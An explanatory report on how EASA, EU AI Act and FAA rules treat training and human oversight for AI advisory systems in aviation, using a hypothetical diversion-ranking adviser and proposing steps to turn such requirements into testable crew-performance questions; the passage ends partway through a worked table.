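# Turning Certification Requirements for AI-Assisted Aviation Systems into Testable Human-Factors Design Questions

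## What is an AI advisory system in aviation, and how is one approved?

An AI advisory system in aviation uses a model trained on past examples to turn data about a flight or a stretch of airspace into a recommendation for a pilot or an air traffic controller, who decides what to do with it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft for the European Union and drafts most of the EU's aviation safety rules. In its March 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance on machine learning, EASA uses the wider term "AI-based system" for any system with at least one part that contains a trained model. The other parts may be ordinary hardware and software. The end user is the person who works with the system in operation.

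A hypothetical cockpit adviser helps crews with diversions, which are landings at an airport other than the planned one. When a crew has to divert, the adviser collects the weather at the airports within reach, the fuel on board, and the length and condition of each runway. It then shows a ranked list of airports with a short reason beside each. The captain picks one, not necessarily the first, and the crew enter the new route by hand. The advice is wrong if a competent pilot with the full facts would reject the ranking as unsafe or clearly inferior. For example, the list might put an airport whose wet runway is too short for the aircraft's landing weight first and a much better airport fourth.

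Some real prototypes are fairly similar to the invented adviser. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed AIR-DA, an Airborne Digital Assistant, within the EU-funded research project JARVIS. According to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, 21 commercial pilots took part in a simulator study of AIR-DA between 29 September and 30 October 2025. The study examined, among other things, how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it sufficiently, and how the assistant affects their workload. The German Aerospace Center leads part of the validation (DLR, 2025). FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, is even closer to the invented adviser. The company says it helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. AVweb reported in September 2026 that FOR-DEC AI was one of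 ten finalists, out of 50 submissions, in a contest at an EASA conference, but being a finalist does not mean the system is approved.

### Who decides and who acts

EASA grades AI-based systems by authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. The 2024 concept paper has six levels, from 1A to 3B. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct end-user interaction and no link to decision-making. The last column below shows a hypothetical version of the diversion adviser for each level.

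| Level | Who decides | Who acts | The adviser at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No decision depends on the output | No operational action follows | Sorts archived weather reports in the background |
| 1A | End user | End user | Shows the expected weather at each airport, without ranking |
| 1B | End user, with the system's support in choosing | End user | Ranks the airports; the crew choose and enter the route |
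| 2A | End user, or the system under the end user's direction | System; the end user can intervene in every action | Sets up the route and approach while the crew monitor |
| 2B | End user and system, with some decisions left to the system under supervision | Both, with tasks reallocated as the flight develops | Discusses options with the pilot and takes over part of the diversion |
| 3A | System; a person can override it when an alert makes that necessary | System | Diverts the aircraft while someone on the ground supervises |
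| 3B | System | System | Diverts the aircraft with nobody supervising |

The invented adviser belongs at Level 1B, for which EASA gives the example of a "cognitive assistant that provides the optimised diversion option". Unlike a Level 1A system, a Level 1B system helps its user choose among alternatives. It can show only some of the available alternatives and still count as 1B, so an adviser that displayed only its three best airports would remain at this level.

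The boundary between Level 1 and Level 2A is less clear. In one passage, EASA says that only the end user acts at Level 1, but a note allows some automatic action at that level, depending on the concept of operations. Elsewhere, EASA places the automatic execution of a person's decision at Level 2A. The level of an adviser with a button that loaded the chosen airport into the autopilot would therefore be open to dispute. EASA says to assume the higher level when in doubt. The example avoids this problem because the crew enter the route themselves.

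A system's level is set by the highest capability it offers and stays fixed through every phase of flight. It measures only how much authority the system has. A system that only makes recommendations can still contribute to an accident, so the approval process grades the severity of possible failures on a separate scale.

### How equipment gets its approval

The organisation that asks for an approval is the applicant. For the adviser, suppose that it is an aircraft manufacturer that wants to install the system in a large passenger aeroplane. It applies to EASA for a type certificate, which covers the design of an aircraft type, or for approval of a change to a design that already has one. (An app on a pilot's tablet would normally take another route, through the rules for airlines' operations.)

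EASA and the applicant first settle the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet. Most of them come from a certification specification, a technical standard for one class of aircraft, such as CS-25 for large aeroplanes. If a design contains something new that the specification does not adequately cover, EASA can add a special condition. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that certification projects were already applying EASA's first two AI concept papers through special conditions.

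The applicant then proposes how it will show that the design meets each requirement. This method is called a means of compliance, and it might be a calculation, a laboratory test, a simulator session with pilots or a flight test. EASA publishes acceptable means of compliance (AMC), which describe methods it has agreed in advance to accept. An applicant may use a different method, but then has to persuade EASA that it is good enough. EASA issues the approval once the applicant has done the work and provided evidence that satisfies EASA.

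Two requirements in CS-25 matter most for an adviser. CS 25.1302 concerns the flight crew. According to EASA, its first three parts aim to keep the design from contributing to crew errors, and the fourth concerns helping the crew manage the errors they still make. CS 25.1309 concerns failures: the more severe the effect of a failure, the less probable the failure must be. The severity levels, in increasing order, are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic.

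Engineers can apply that principle directly to hardware, whose random failures they can count, but not to software, because nobody assigns a failure probability to a piece of code. Aviation instead uses an assurance level, which sets how rigorously software must be developed and checked. For aircraft, the levels run from A, for items whose errors could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, for those with no effect on safety.

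The adviser learned from labelled examples. For now, EASA does not accept items at levels A or B inside the AI part of such a system, so the highest level allowed is C, which corresponds to major failures. The equivalent limit in air traffic management excludes software assurance levels 1 and 2. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes lower an item's level by backing it with a second, independent item, but EASA does not allow this within the AI part. The adviser's manufacturer must therefore be able to argue that a wrong ranking would have at most a major effect, and much of that argument will probably depend on what the crew do with the ranking.

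The AI-specific material is still guidance or proposals. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet replied to them. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual aviation domains. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and further AI techniques. An applicant in autumn 2026 therefore works from existing specifications, special conditions and guidance that may still change.

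Tools for controllers fall under Regulation (EU) 2017/373. A provider of air traffic services that changes its equipment must assess the safety of the whole change, including procedures and people, and the competent authority approves the change. EASA acknowledges that this regulation doesn't require human factors to be built into the design of the equipment, and points applicants to existing assessment methods, such as those from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme. An advisory system for controllers therefore has fewer legal human-factors requirements to meet than one for pilots.

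### Approval of the training

Pilots need training to use a certified design. Authorities approve that training separately from the aircraft, and the decision often falls to a national authority rather than EASA. To fly a large aeroplane, a pilot needs a type rating, an entry in the licence for that type, and earns it on a course at an approved training organisation. The authority that oversees the organisation approves the course. Airlines then retrain their pilots at regular intervals under programmes that also need approval.

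The operational suitability data link an aircraft's design to its pilots' training. Under the EU's certification regulation, Regulation (EU) No 748/2012, an aircraft manufacturer has to prepare these data for a new type, and EASA approves them alongside the design. They include the minimum syllabus for the pilots' type rating, data for qualifying simulators, and the master list of equipment that may be out of order at departure. Training organisations build their courses on the syllabus and can add to its mandatory elements, but they cannot simply leave them out.

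A change to the aircraft can require the manufacturer to review the data. If it adds the diversion adviser to an aeroplane already in service, it has to work out whether pilots need knowledge or practice that the existing syllabus lacks. If crews in its tests overlook a certain kind of bad ranking until someone shows them an example, the manufacturer could redesign the display, propose an exercise for the minimum syllabus, or do both. If the exercise becomes mandatory, every organisation that teaches the type must include it.

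The design also depends on the training. EASA reads CS 25.1302 as requiring that cockpit design, procedures and training together allow crews to manage errors efficiently, and it asks applicants for AI-based systems to state what training they assume their end users have had. If that training never takes place, the authority can learn little about ordinary crews from evidence gathered with well-prepared test pilots. Controllers have no direct equivalent of the operational suitability data. They qualify for a particular unit on courses that the unit's provider writes and the authority approves.

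### Human factors and advice that looks normal

Human factors specialists study how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment, procedures and each other, and apply the findings to design and training. Two of their standard concerns are workload and situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting how it will develop. For the adviser, a specialist might ask whether a captain short of time notices that the top-ranked airport was ranked using a three-hour-old weather report.

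Conventional equipment often alerts the crew when it fails. If a fuel sensor breaks, for example, a computer rejects the implausible reading, a caution light comes on, and the crew turn to a checklist. Some conventional failures are silent, and ordinary software can contain errors that surface only in rare conditions, but engineers write that software to explicit requirements and can check its behaviour against them. A trained model's performance, as EASA observes, depends heavily on the data, and requirements passed down from the system to its parts may not fully describe the model's behaviour.

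Suppose the adviser's training data contained many landings on wet runways and many in strong crosswinds, but few with both. One evening, an airport has both, and the model underestimates the danger there and ranks that airport first. Nothing has broken, the list has its usual format, and the reason given for the top airport is as plausible as on any other day. No alert sounds because the wind and the runway condition are each within their normal range.

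The adviser also does not learn from the evening's mistake, because EASA's guidance covers only models frozen at the time of approval. If, like most such models, it gives identical outputs for identical inputs, it will produce the same ranking whenever the same conditions recur, on every aircraft that carries that version. By contrast, a broken sensor affects only one aircraft, until a mechanic replaces it. Thousands of uneventful flights may provide very little evidence about the adviser's error if few of them combined a wet runway with a strong crosswind.

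The first safeguard is to define the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the applicant designed the AI part of the system. For the adviser, it might include paved runways of at least 1,800 metres, weather reports less than an hour old, and a crosswind limit that falls as the runway gets wetter. EASA wants the applicant to specify each parameter's range and distribution, and the dependencies between parameters, such as the one between crosswind and wetness. It also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay inside the ODD and whether its outputs and their confidence levels stay within set limits.

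Such monitoring would catch an airport with an outdated weather report, but it would miss data that fall inside the ODD only because a relevant parameter was overlooked when the ODD was defined. EASA calls such data a novelty. A newly resurfaced runway with unusually poor grip would be a novelty if no parameter described the surface.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raises a more drastic concern in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on the proposed rules. It warns that at the limits of the ODD, an AI-based system may stop answering or may offer made-up solutions without telling the user. The association cites no incident. The warning applies better to a system that composes free text than to one that can only reorder a fixed list of airports, though a reordered list can be just as wrong.

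### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The consequences of a wrong ranking depend on the crew. Trust is the end user's attitude towards the system, and researchers measure it by asking the user. A captain who says she expects the adviser to be right in nearly every diversion has high trust in it. Reliance is what the end user does with the advice, and observers can measure it by watching whether the captain takes the top-ranked airport and what she checks before deciding.

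A pilot's trust in an advisory system can differ from their reliance on it. With smoke in the cabin, a captain who doubts the system may still take its first suggestion because there is no time to compare airports, while a colleague who trusts it completely may check every airport out of habit. EASA's glossary does not clearly separate the two, since it defines reliance as the state of an end user who chooses "to depend on or to trust in" the system. For testing, it is more useful to define reliance by what the pilot does, because a captain's answers to a questionnaire do not show whether she looked at the weather.

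Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to miss what the system fails to report, instead of checking other information. A captain might accept the airport the system ranks first although another display shows a crosswind beyond the aircraft's limit. She might also never consider the nearest suitable airport because the system left it off the list. One bad choice does not establish automation bias, because she may have checked the weather herself and misread it.

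## What do the rules require of training on AI advice?

EU law on training pilots and air traffic controllers does not yet contain any requirement specific to AI advice. Applicants and airlines instead use a general rule on cockpit equipment, an AI law that applies to aviation indirectly, and guidance from EASA. All three assume or call for trained end users, but none specifies how reliably a trained pilot should recognise a wrong recommendation.

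| Text | Status in autumn 2026 | Content on training |
|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1302, part of CS-25 since 2007 | Binding on an applicant through the certification basis | Equipment must suit crews trained in its use and help them manage their errors |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | Binding, but Article 14 reaches aviation mainly through later aviation rules | AI literacy; awareness of automation bias |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02, March 2024 | Guidance | Six objectives and two provisions on assumed training, warnings, over-reliance, skills, syllabuses and licences |
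| NPA 2025-07, November 2025 | Proposal; EASA's replies to comments pending in September 2026 | A general framework, with changes to individual aviation rules to follow |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03, June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | Extends the guidance to more automated systems and further AI techniques |

### The cockpit rule on crew errors

CS 25.1302 is a certification specification, so it becomes binding only when EASA includes it in the certification basis for a design, as it normally does for a large aeroplane. The applicant must then show that the equipment allows qualified crew members "trained in its use" to perform their tasks safely.

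The rule doesn't specify the content or length of that training. For the diversion adviser, a crew could count as trained after reading two pages of a manual or after spending a day in a simulator. The same display might pass with one crew and fail with the other, so the manufacturer must decide what its test pilots will learn before it can test compliance.

Part (d) of the rule requires the equipment, as far as practicable, to enable pilots to manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make when using it in service. The rule assumes that the crew act in good faith, and it excludes errors of skill in flying the aeroplane by hand.

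Suppose the adviser ranks the airport with the short, wet runway first and the captain accepts it. The bad ranking is a failure of the adviser, which CS 25.1309 covers. The captain's acceptance is a crew error, so CS 25.1302(d) applies too. EASA supports this reading in its 2024 concept paper, which lists errors of commission that occur when end users trust an AI output without critically evaluating it. EASA expects such errors to become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and from 2A to 2B.

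The manufacturer has to enable the crew to manage the error, but does not have to ensure that they do. If the adviser showed the required landing distance beside the length of each runway, a crew could spot the mistake, but some crews would still miss it. EASA sets no acceptable rate for such misses. In its summary of the accompanying guidance, it describes the probabilities of flight-crew error as impossible to predict.

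EASA considers CS 25.1302 a valid initial framework for Level 1 systems. It developed most of its additional human-factors objectives for Levels 2A and 2B, and its new human-factors material for Level 1B is mainly about explanations. The main human-factors requirement for an adviser that only ranks airports is therefore still CS 25.1302, a general rule that EASA and industry developed with conventional automation in mind.

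### The AI Act's indirect route into aviation

The European Union adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in June 2024. In its original wording, Article 4 obliges organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf. The organisation has to consider what these people already know and the context in which they use the system. The duty began to apply on 2 February 2025.

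Article 4 contains no syllabus or test. In Halldale's article on the proposed rules, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, points training organisations to Article 4 and suggests they start with a training programme for staff. Such a programme might teach a pilot what a trained model is and why its behaviour depends on data, but the pilot could complete it without ever seeing the adviser rank a bad airport first.

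Article 14 addresses the problem more directly. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI safety components in certain regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the system's limits, detecting anomalies, and disregarding or overriding an output. Providers must also enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when it makes recommendations for human decisions. The diversion adviser makes such recommendations, but this requirement concerns awareness, and a captain who can explain automation bias in a classroom can still skip the weather page during a diversion.

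For aviation, these requirements work mainly through Article 108 of the AI Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation safety regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. When the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 14 and Article 9, and under Article 9 a provider's risk management can extend to training the organisations that use its system.

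Section 2 does not include Article 26, which requires those organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Article 108 therefore does not carry the Act's clearest training duty for overseers into aviation. In its 2024 wording, Article 108 covers rulemaking on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft, but not on the licensing of pilots or controllers.

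The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission's original proposal would have turned Article 4 into a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy, and extended the instruction in Article 108 to further areas of aviation law. Anyone who relies on either article should check the amended text against the 2024 wording.

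### Assumed training and warnings

EASA's concept paper is more detailed than the cockpit rule or the AI Act. It contains objectives for applicants, provisions for organisations, and some "anticipated" means of compliance, which are EASA's early ideas about how to meet them. EASA describes the objectives as a first usable set rather than definitive or detailed guidance. They can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to them in a certification review item, a document it uses to handle particular issues during certification.

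Under Objective CO-01, the applicant should list the end users, their roles and responsibilities, and their expected expertise. The list should include the applicant's assumptions about training, qualifications and skills. For the diversion adviser, the manufacturer might write that both pilots hold a type rating and have completed a two-hour course on the adviser.

EASA gives no method for checking such an assumption. A manufacturer could meet the wording of CO-01 by accurately describing a course that leaves most pilots unable to tell a good ranking from a bad one. The manufacturer could also assume a skill level that ordinary crews lose within a year.

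Another objective in the paper, SA-03, could help. Under it, applicants set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for confirming in service that their design assumptions hold. Assumed training is arguably one of these assumptions, although EASA does not describe it that way. The manufacturer could use recorded data to see how often crews open the weather page before they accept the first airport. It would still need to decide what frequency was too low, and a pilot may open the page without reading it.

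Objectives EXP-18 and EXP-19 cover warnings from the system's monitoring. Under EXP-18, end users' training and instructions should include procedures for responding to the ODD and confidence monitors. For example, if the adviser flags a weather report as too old, the procedure might be for the crew to ignore the ranking and obtain a new report.

EASA does not say who is responsible for meeting objective EXP-18. The manufacturer would probably draft the procedure and propose any necessary training through the operational suitability data, and airlines and training organisations would then teach it. EXP-18 is satisfied once the procedure is in the training material. It sets no standard for how many crews notice the warning, interpret it correctly or follow the procedure under time pressure.

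Under EXP-19, end users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions so that they can take appropriate corrective action "in a timely manner". Again, EASA names no responsible party and gives no time limit. A warning that appears after the crew have entered the new route might be timely when the aircraft is an hour from the airport but too late during an approach.

Both objectives depend on the system detecting a problem. If the adviser underestimates the combined danger of a wet runway and a crosswind, and its confidence stays high, neither monitor produces a warning, and the crew has no cue to use the procedures taught under EXP-18. A crew could handle every warning correctly and still have no training for this case, in which the display looks normal.

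### Over-reliance, new skills and lost skills

Under Objective ET-02, which has the most demanding wording, the applicant should ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating overreliance", attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation. EASA adds that systems that could create these effects are not acceptable in aviation.

Taken literally, this objective would rule out almost any useful adviser, because a system that is right in nearly every diversion gives crews a reason to check it less, which creates some potential for over-reliance. EASA softens the objective by distinguishing suitable reliance from over-reliance. It explains that the difference lies in the end user's capacity to perform oversight. Applicants should verify in their tests that end users can perform it.

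That makes the objective easier to meet, but it then concerns ability rather than behaviour. A captain has the capacity to oversee the adviser if she can open the weather page, understand it and reject the ranking. She may have that capacity on every flight but use it on one in ten. A test in which an instructor asks her to check the ranking would show that she can do so, but not how often she does it unprompted. EASA also refers applicants to Objective IMP-09 for these tests, but its own summary list gives that number to an objective on model stability. EASA leaves the applicant to decide which wrong recommendations to present and how many crews must reject them.

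Under Objective ET-07, the applicant should identify the new skills people need to work with the system and close any gaps in training. (EASA writes "skills" in the main text and "competencies" in its summary list.) To identify these skills, the applicant compares past working practice with what the system will require. Theoretical and practical training should follow, then a period of on-the-job mentoring, to make sure the skills result in "successful and safe work performance".

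The comparison would probably show that the diversion adviser changes the pilots' task from gathering the weather, estimating the fuel and building their own shortlist to judging the system's shortlist and noticing when a suitable airport is missing. EASA does not list skills of this kind or define successful performance. The mentoring it suggests also suits some jobs better than others. A controller may use an advisory tool hundreds of times during a few weeks of supervised work, while an airline pilot may not divert once in that time. A mentor in the cockpit might therefore never see the pilot handle a real diversion, let alone one in which the system ranks the airports wrongly.

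Under Objective ET-08, the applicant should assess the risk that end users will lose existing skills, and reduce it through a training needs analysis and suitable training. EASA suggests practice in a controlled environment and an evaluation at the end of the programme to check that skills remain adequate. The effort should match the level of the system, and measures should be stricter for Level 2B than for Level 2A. EASA does not explain in this passage how much effort would be enough at Level 1B.

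Pilots lose skills over months or years of normal work, so an assessment at the end of a course measures them when they are likely to be at their best. The manufacturer would learn more by asking pilots who have used the adviser for two years to plan a diversion without it. EASA does not specify an interval, a baseline for comparison or a minimum score. Skill loss also makes wrong advice harder to catch, because a pilot who can no longer build a sensible shortlist from the raw data has little to compare the adviser's list with.

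### The syllabus and the licence

Under Provision ORG-07 of EASA's concept paper, the organisation should adapt its training processes to the specific features of AI. EASA anticipates that this will cover the competencies people need to deal with AI-based systems and changes to the training syllabus.

It is not entirely clear who has to do this. The provision refers to "the organisation", while the accompanying text gives the task to "the applicant". An aircraft manufacturer can propose a syllabus and support it with evidence, but it does not run most of the courses. The training organisations that run courses may know little about when the model fails. For the adviser, manufacturers and training organisations would have to share that information, and EASA does not describe how.

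Neither ORG-07 nor the list of topics that EASA places before it mentions recognising wrong advice or practising in a simulator. The list covers the basic concepts of AI, the capabilities and levels of systems, human factors (including explainability), interfaces between AI systems, ethics, safety management, information security, and anything else relevant to a particular job. EASA calls much of this awareness training and wants personnel at every level, including top management, to receive it.

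An airline could cover each topic in a half-day classroom course. Pilots would learn that the adviser is a Level 1B system, that it has an ODD, and that people tend to over-rely on such systems, but they would not have to practise rejecting a plausible ranking while flying an aeroplane with a technical problem. EASA allows further elements specific to a device or environment, so a manufacturer could add that exercise, but ORG-07 neither requires it nor sets a standard for passing it.

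The omission is a little surprising because EASA identifies the problem in the same paper. In its discussion of errors, it warns that AI-based systems may fail in unexpected ways and that end users may lack the training to recognise and respond to cascading failures. It also warns that people may rely on a system without understanding its limitations. For the concept of operations, which is the applicant's description of how people will use the system, EASA calls for scenarios in which the system does not perform as expected. Applicants could use those scenarios in simulator training, but EASA does not tell them to.

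The general wording is defensible because the guidance covers systems for maintenance, aerodromes and air traffic management as well as cockpits, and a mandatory simulator exercise would make little sense for some of them. A fixed list of errors could also become outdated quickly, or encourage training organisations to teach only those errors. EASA could avoid these problems by requiring applicants to justify the exercises they chose, including a decision to have none, but ORG-07 does not require this.

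Under provision ORG-08, organisations that operate AI-based systems should ensure that their end users' licences and certificates account for the specific features of AI. An airline can check that its pilots hold the right licences and add its own training, but only legislators and authorities can change what a licence requires. EASA offers no anticipated method for ORG-08, and it leaves open whether a pilot would need a licence entry for a particular AI adviser, a general qualification in AI, or just an extra part in an existing course.

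EASA considers it equally important to train instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors. For a system like the adviser, their training seems at least as practical a concern as the wording of the licence. An examiner who has seen only correct rankings may struggle to judge whether a captain questioned a wrong one for good reasons or by luck.

### What the newer proposals change

EASA has since started to turn the concept paper into rules. The *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* divides this work, which builds on Issue 02, into four parts. The first two produce a general framework in response to the AI Act and a set of acceptable means of compliance to go with it. The other two adapt the rules for individual aviation domains.

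NPA 2025-07 is a proposal for the general framework. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice to industry from the Czech Civil Aviation Authority. The proposal's title refers to detailed specifications with associated means of compliance and guidance. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

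The changes to training law depend on the domain-specific work. EASA intends to amend the regulations on aircrew, air operations and controllers' licences, among others. The rulemaking task therefore extends to licensing, which the 2024 wording of Article 108 did not mention. EASA had not yet issued its second proposal, due in 2026, when AVweb reported on the rulemaking on 10 September. Until EASA finishes this work and the Commission adopts the necessary amendments, an airline has no new legal duty to teach its pilots about wrong AI advice.

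EASA has also moved over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation from the consultation period. The rest of ET-02 remains as an objective on human attachment. The slides also set the ethics and training objectives beside Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the AI Act, which suggests that EASA sees these objectives as part of its response to the Act.

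The move could change how manufacturers deal with over-reliance. In an ethics assessment, a manufacturer might use a policy and a written argument. The human-factors objectives also cover error management and display design, which engineers commonly evaluate with pilots. However, the move does not give the objective an acceptance criterion, so a manufacturer could still choose a weak test.

EASA's public description of the proposal is similarly general about people. In Halldale's article, the agency says explainability and human-centred design are meant to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. It also says that, to monitor systems throughout their life, organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. It does not mention indicators for crew performance.

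Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026. Its main additions, Level 3 systems and techniques such as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, have little bearing on an adviser that ranks airports for two pilots. None of the changes EASA (2026) announced directly concerns end-user training.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial, unsigned blog post about the opening chapters, suggests some reorganisation as well. It describes a block of guidance called "human-centred design" and two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and in delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring. The post links both forms to Article 14 of the AI Act. Remote oversight would be a different task to train for than working with an AI adviser, because the person would have to understand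 a situation quickly after a period without close involvement.

Issue 02 is still the latest version EASA has finalised. Applicants who use it should expect the numbering of its objectives to change, and possibly the wording.

### Weaker design rules for controllers' tools

EASA's objectives also apply to air traffic management, but fewer binding rules support them there. One of EASA's examples of a Level 1B system is a tool that improves the sequence of aircraft on final approach. If such a tool recommends a bad sequence, a controller can make the same kind of error as a captain given a bad list of airports. But no counterpart to CS 25.1302(d) applies to the tool's designer, so the designer has no general duty to help the controller manage that error.

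The closest requirement is the safety assessment of changes under Regulation (EU) 2017/373. EASA concludes that this assessment should cover a new tool's effect on people, but from a safety perspective and not necessarily a human-factors one. The regulation also contains rules on controllers' fatigue, stress, rosters and use of psychoactive substances, but EASA considers these largely irrelevant to AI and unsuitable as a basis for new AI requirements.

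Under Regulation (EU) 2015/340, which governs controllers' licences, training organisations must provide conversion training when the safety assessment of a change identifies a need for it. Suppose a provider assesses what happens if the sequencing tool stops working but overlooks the possibility that it will produce a plausible but wrong sequence. Its course may then train controllers to work without the tool and omit the harder task of judging whether to follow its advice.

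The provider knows its own airspace, traffic and procedures, so under this arrangement it can adapt the training to one unit more closely than an aircraft manufacturer can adapt a syllabus to every airline. But the quality of the training then depends heavily on whether the people doing the assessment think of wrong advice as a hazard.

### The position in the United States

In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, adopted a rule on flight-crew errors, 14 CFR 25.1302, that closely matches the European one. An American manufacturer of the diversion adviser would therefore have to show that trained crews could use it safely and that its design helped them manage their errors.

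In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA favours an incremental approach to AI within the existing aviation safety system. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA also warns against treating AI as if it were a person and wants responsibility to stay with the people who design and use a system. The roadmap contains principles and planned work rather than numbered objectives for applicants, so it has no direct equivalent of ET-07 or ORG-07.

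The FAA's Flight Standardization Board evaluates an aircraft type and determines what training its pilots need. Airlines then submit their own training programmes for FAA approval. If the board found that pilots regularly accepted a certain kind of wrong ranking, it could call for training on that specific error. The 2024 roadmap contains no instruction for the board to look for such cases and no performance standard for pilots to meet.

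## How does a training requirement become a testable design question?

A certification authority may want to know whether crews understand the diversion adviser, but no test can settle that question as worded. A captain could explain how the adviser ranks airports and still accept a bad ranking, and two inspectors watching her could disagree about whether she understood the system. A manufacturer can test the narrower question of whether, when the adviser's data don't show that a runway is closed, crews reject the recommendation to divert there before they commit to the airport. This question specifies a condition and a behaviour that an observer can see, and a crew that heads for the closed runway has clearly failed.

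The narrower question still can't be tested until someone specifies how much time the crews have, how they could learn of the closure, and how many of them are allowed to get it wrong.

### Seven steps from a duty to a test

A manufacturer could get from a general requirement to a complete test in seven steps:

1. Isolate one duty in the requirement.
2. Name the user and the task.
3. State the harmful outcome.
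4. Choose a behaviour that an observer can see.
5. Fix the conditions: the workload, the time available and the type of error.
6. Set an acceptance criterion and give the reason for it.
7. Decide whether a failure calls for a redesign, a procedure or training.

This procedure combines published methods, and no authority has adopted it. The idea of phrasing requirements as questions that a team answers with evidence comes from HAIKU, an EU-funded research project on AI assistants in aviation. HAIKU also provides methods for describing the task and finding out how it can go wrong. The steps on conditions, criteria and redesign draw on HUCAN, a SESAR project on certifying advanced automation. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe an assessment cycle in which a team defines the difference between acceptable and unacceptable performance, identifies conditions that vary, builds critical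 scenarios from them and feeds the results back into the design. The procedure adds the rule that each duty gets its own observable behaviour.

Isolating the duty matters because many requirements contain several. Article 14 of the AI Act covers detecting anomalies and overriding outputs, among other things. A captain might detect a bad ranking but fail to override it because the first officer has already entered the route. If a test recorded only the airport where the aircraft ended up, the manufacturer would know that the crew had failed but not what to fix.

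The users should be ordinary airline pilots with the training the manufacturer assumes, and the task should be one they would face in service. In the closed-runway example, the task might be choosing another airport during cruise after a storm has closed the destination. The harmful outcome is the crew committing to an airport where they cannot land. Following the adviser is not harmful in itself, because its advice is usually right.

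"Commit" also needs a definition. It could mean telling air traffic control, entering the new route, or no longer having enough fuel to reach another suitable airport. The fuel limit matters most for safety, but a crew that changes its mind just before reaching it has already used most of its fuel margin. The manufacturer could require crews to reject the airport before entering the route and, for crews that don't, record how much fuel was left when they noticed their mistake.

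As the observable behaviour, choosing another airport is better evidence than opening the page of airport notices. Some crews will reject the closed airport for an irrelevant reason, such as a dislike of its taxiways, so the tester should ask them afterwards why they rejected it. The test also needs runs with correct rankings, because otherwise a crew that rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

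The test is fair only if crews have some way to discover the closure, perhaps through a notice in their briefing package or the airport's recorded broadcast. If they have none, the manufacturer has found a serious design problem but learned nothing about the crew's ability to recognise wrong advice. Lanzi and colleagues want assessments to cover common variations, such as transmission delays and differences in how people interpret information, and rare ones, such as system failures and extreme weather. A crew might find the notice easily given ten quiet minutes but never open the page while dealing with a hydraulic fault.

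The closed runway is also only one example of a type of error, in which a relevant fact is missing from the data. The manufacturer could pass the test by connecting the adviser to a better source of runway closures. That would be an improvement, but the data might still not show that an airport's fire service goes off duty at ten. To test for the type of error, the manufacturer should vary the missing fact between crews.

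The acceptance criterion is the hardest part to justify. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the adviser ranks an unusable airport first in one diversion in 1,000, and the manufacturer's safety argument allows crews to commit to such an airport in one diversion in 10,000. Crews must then reject at least nine in ten of these recommendations. This calculation assumes that simulator results carry over to real flights, although EASA considers the probabilities of crew error unpredictable. It may be easier to defend a requirement that crews with the adviser commit to an unusable airport no more often than crews who plan the same diversion by hand.

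### Three requirements worked through

The table applies the steps to three requirements. Every number in it is illustrative, and no authority has set or endorsed any of them.

| Step | Recognising wrong advice | Over-reliance | Confidence warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Detect and reject a wrong ranking (CS 25.1302(d); AI Act, Article 14) | Keep overseeing the adviser after it has been right many times (ET-02) | Respond correctly and in time to a warning of low confidence (EXP-18, EXP-19) |
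| User and task | Two airline pilots choose a diversion airport during cruise | Two airline pilots fly ten short diversion exercises over two days | Two airline pilots have a ranking on the display and are about to choose |
| Harmful outcome | They commit to an airport with a closed runway | They stop checking, so a wrong ranking would get through | They choose an airport from a ranking that the system has flagged as doubtful |
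| Observable behaviour | They choose another airport before entering the route | Without a prompt, they compare the top airport with a source outside the adviser before entering the route | They set the ranking aside and compare the airports from other data |
| Conditions | The closure is in the notices but not in the adviser's data; hydraulic fault; ten minutes | Nine correct rankings, then a wrong one; normal workload; briefing does not mention AI errors | Warning appears during a radio call; eight minutes to decide |
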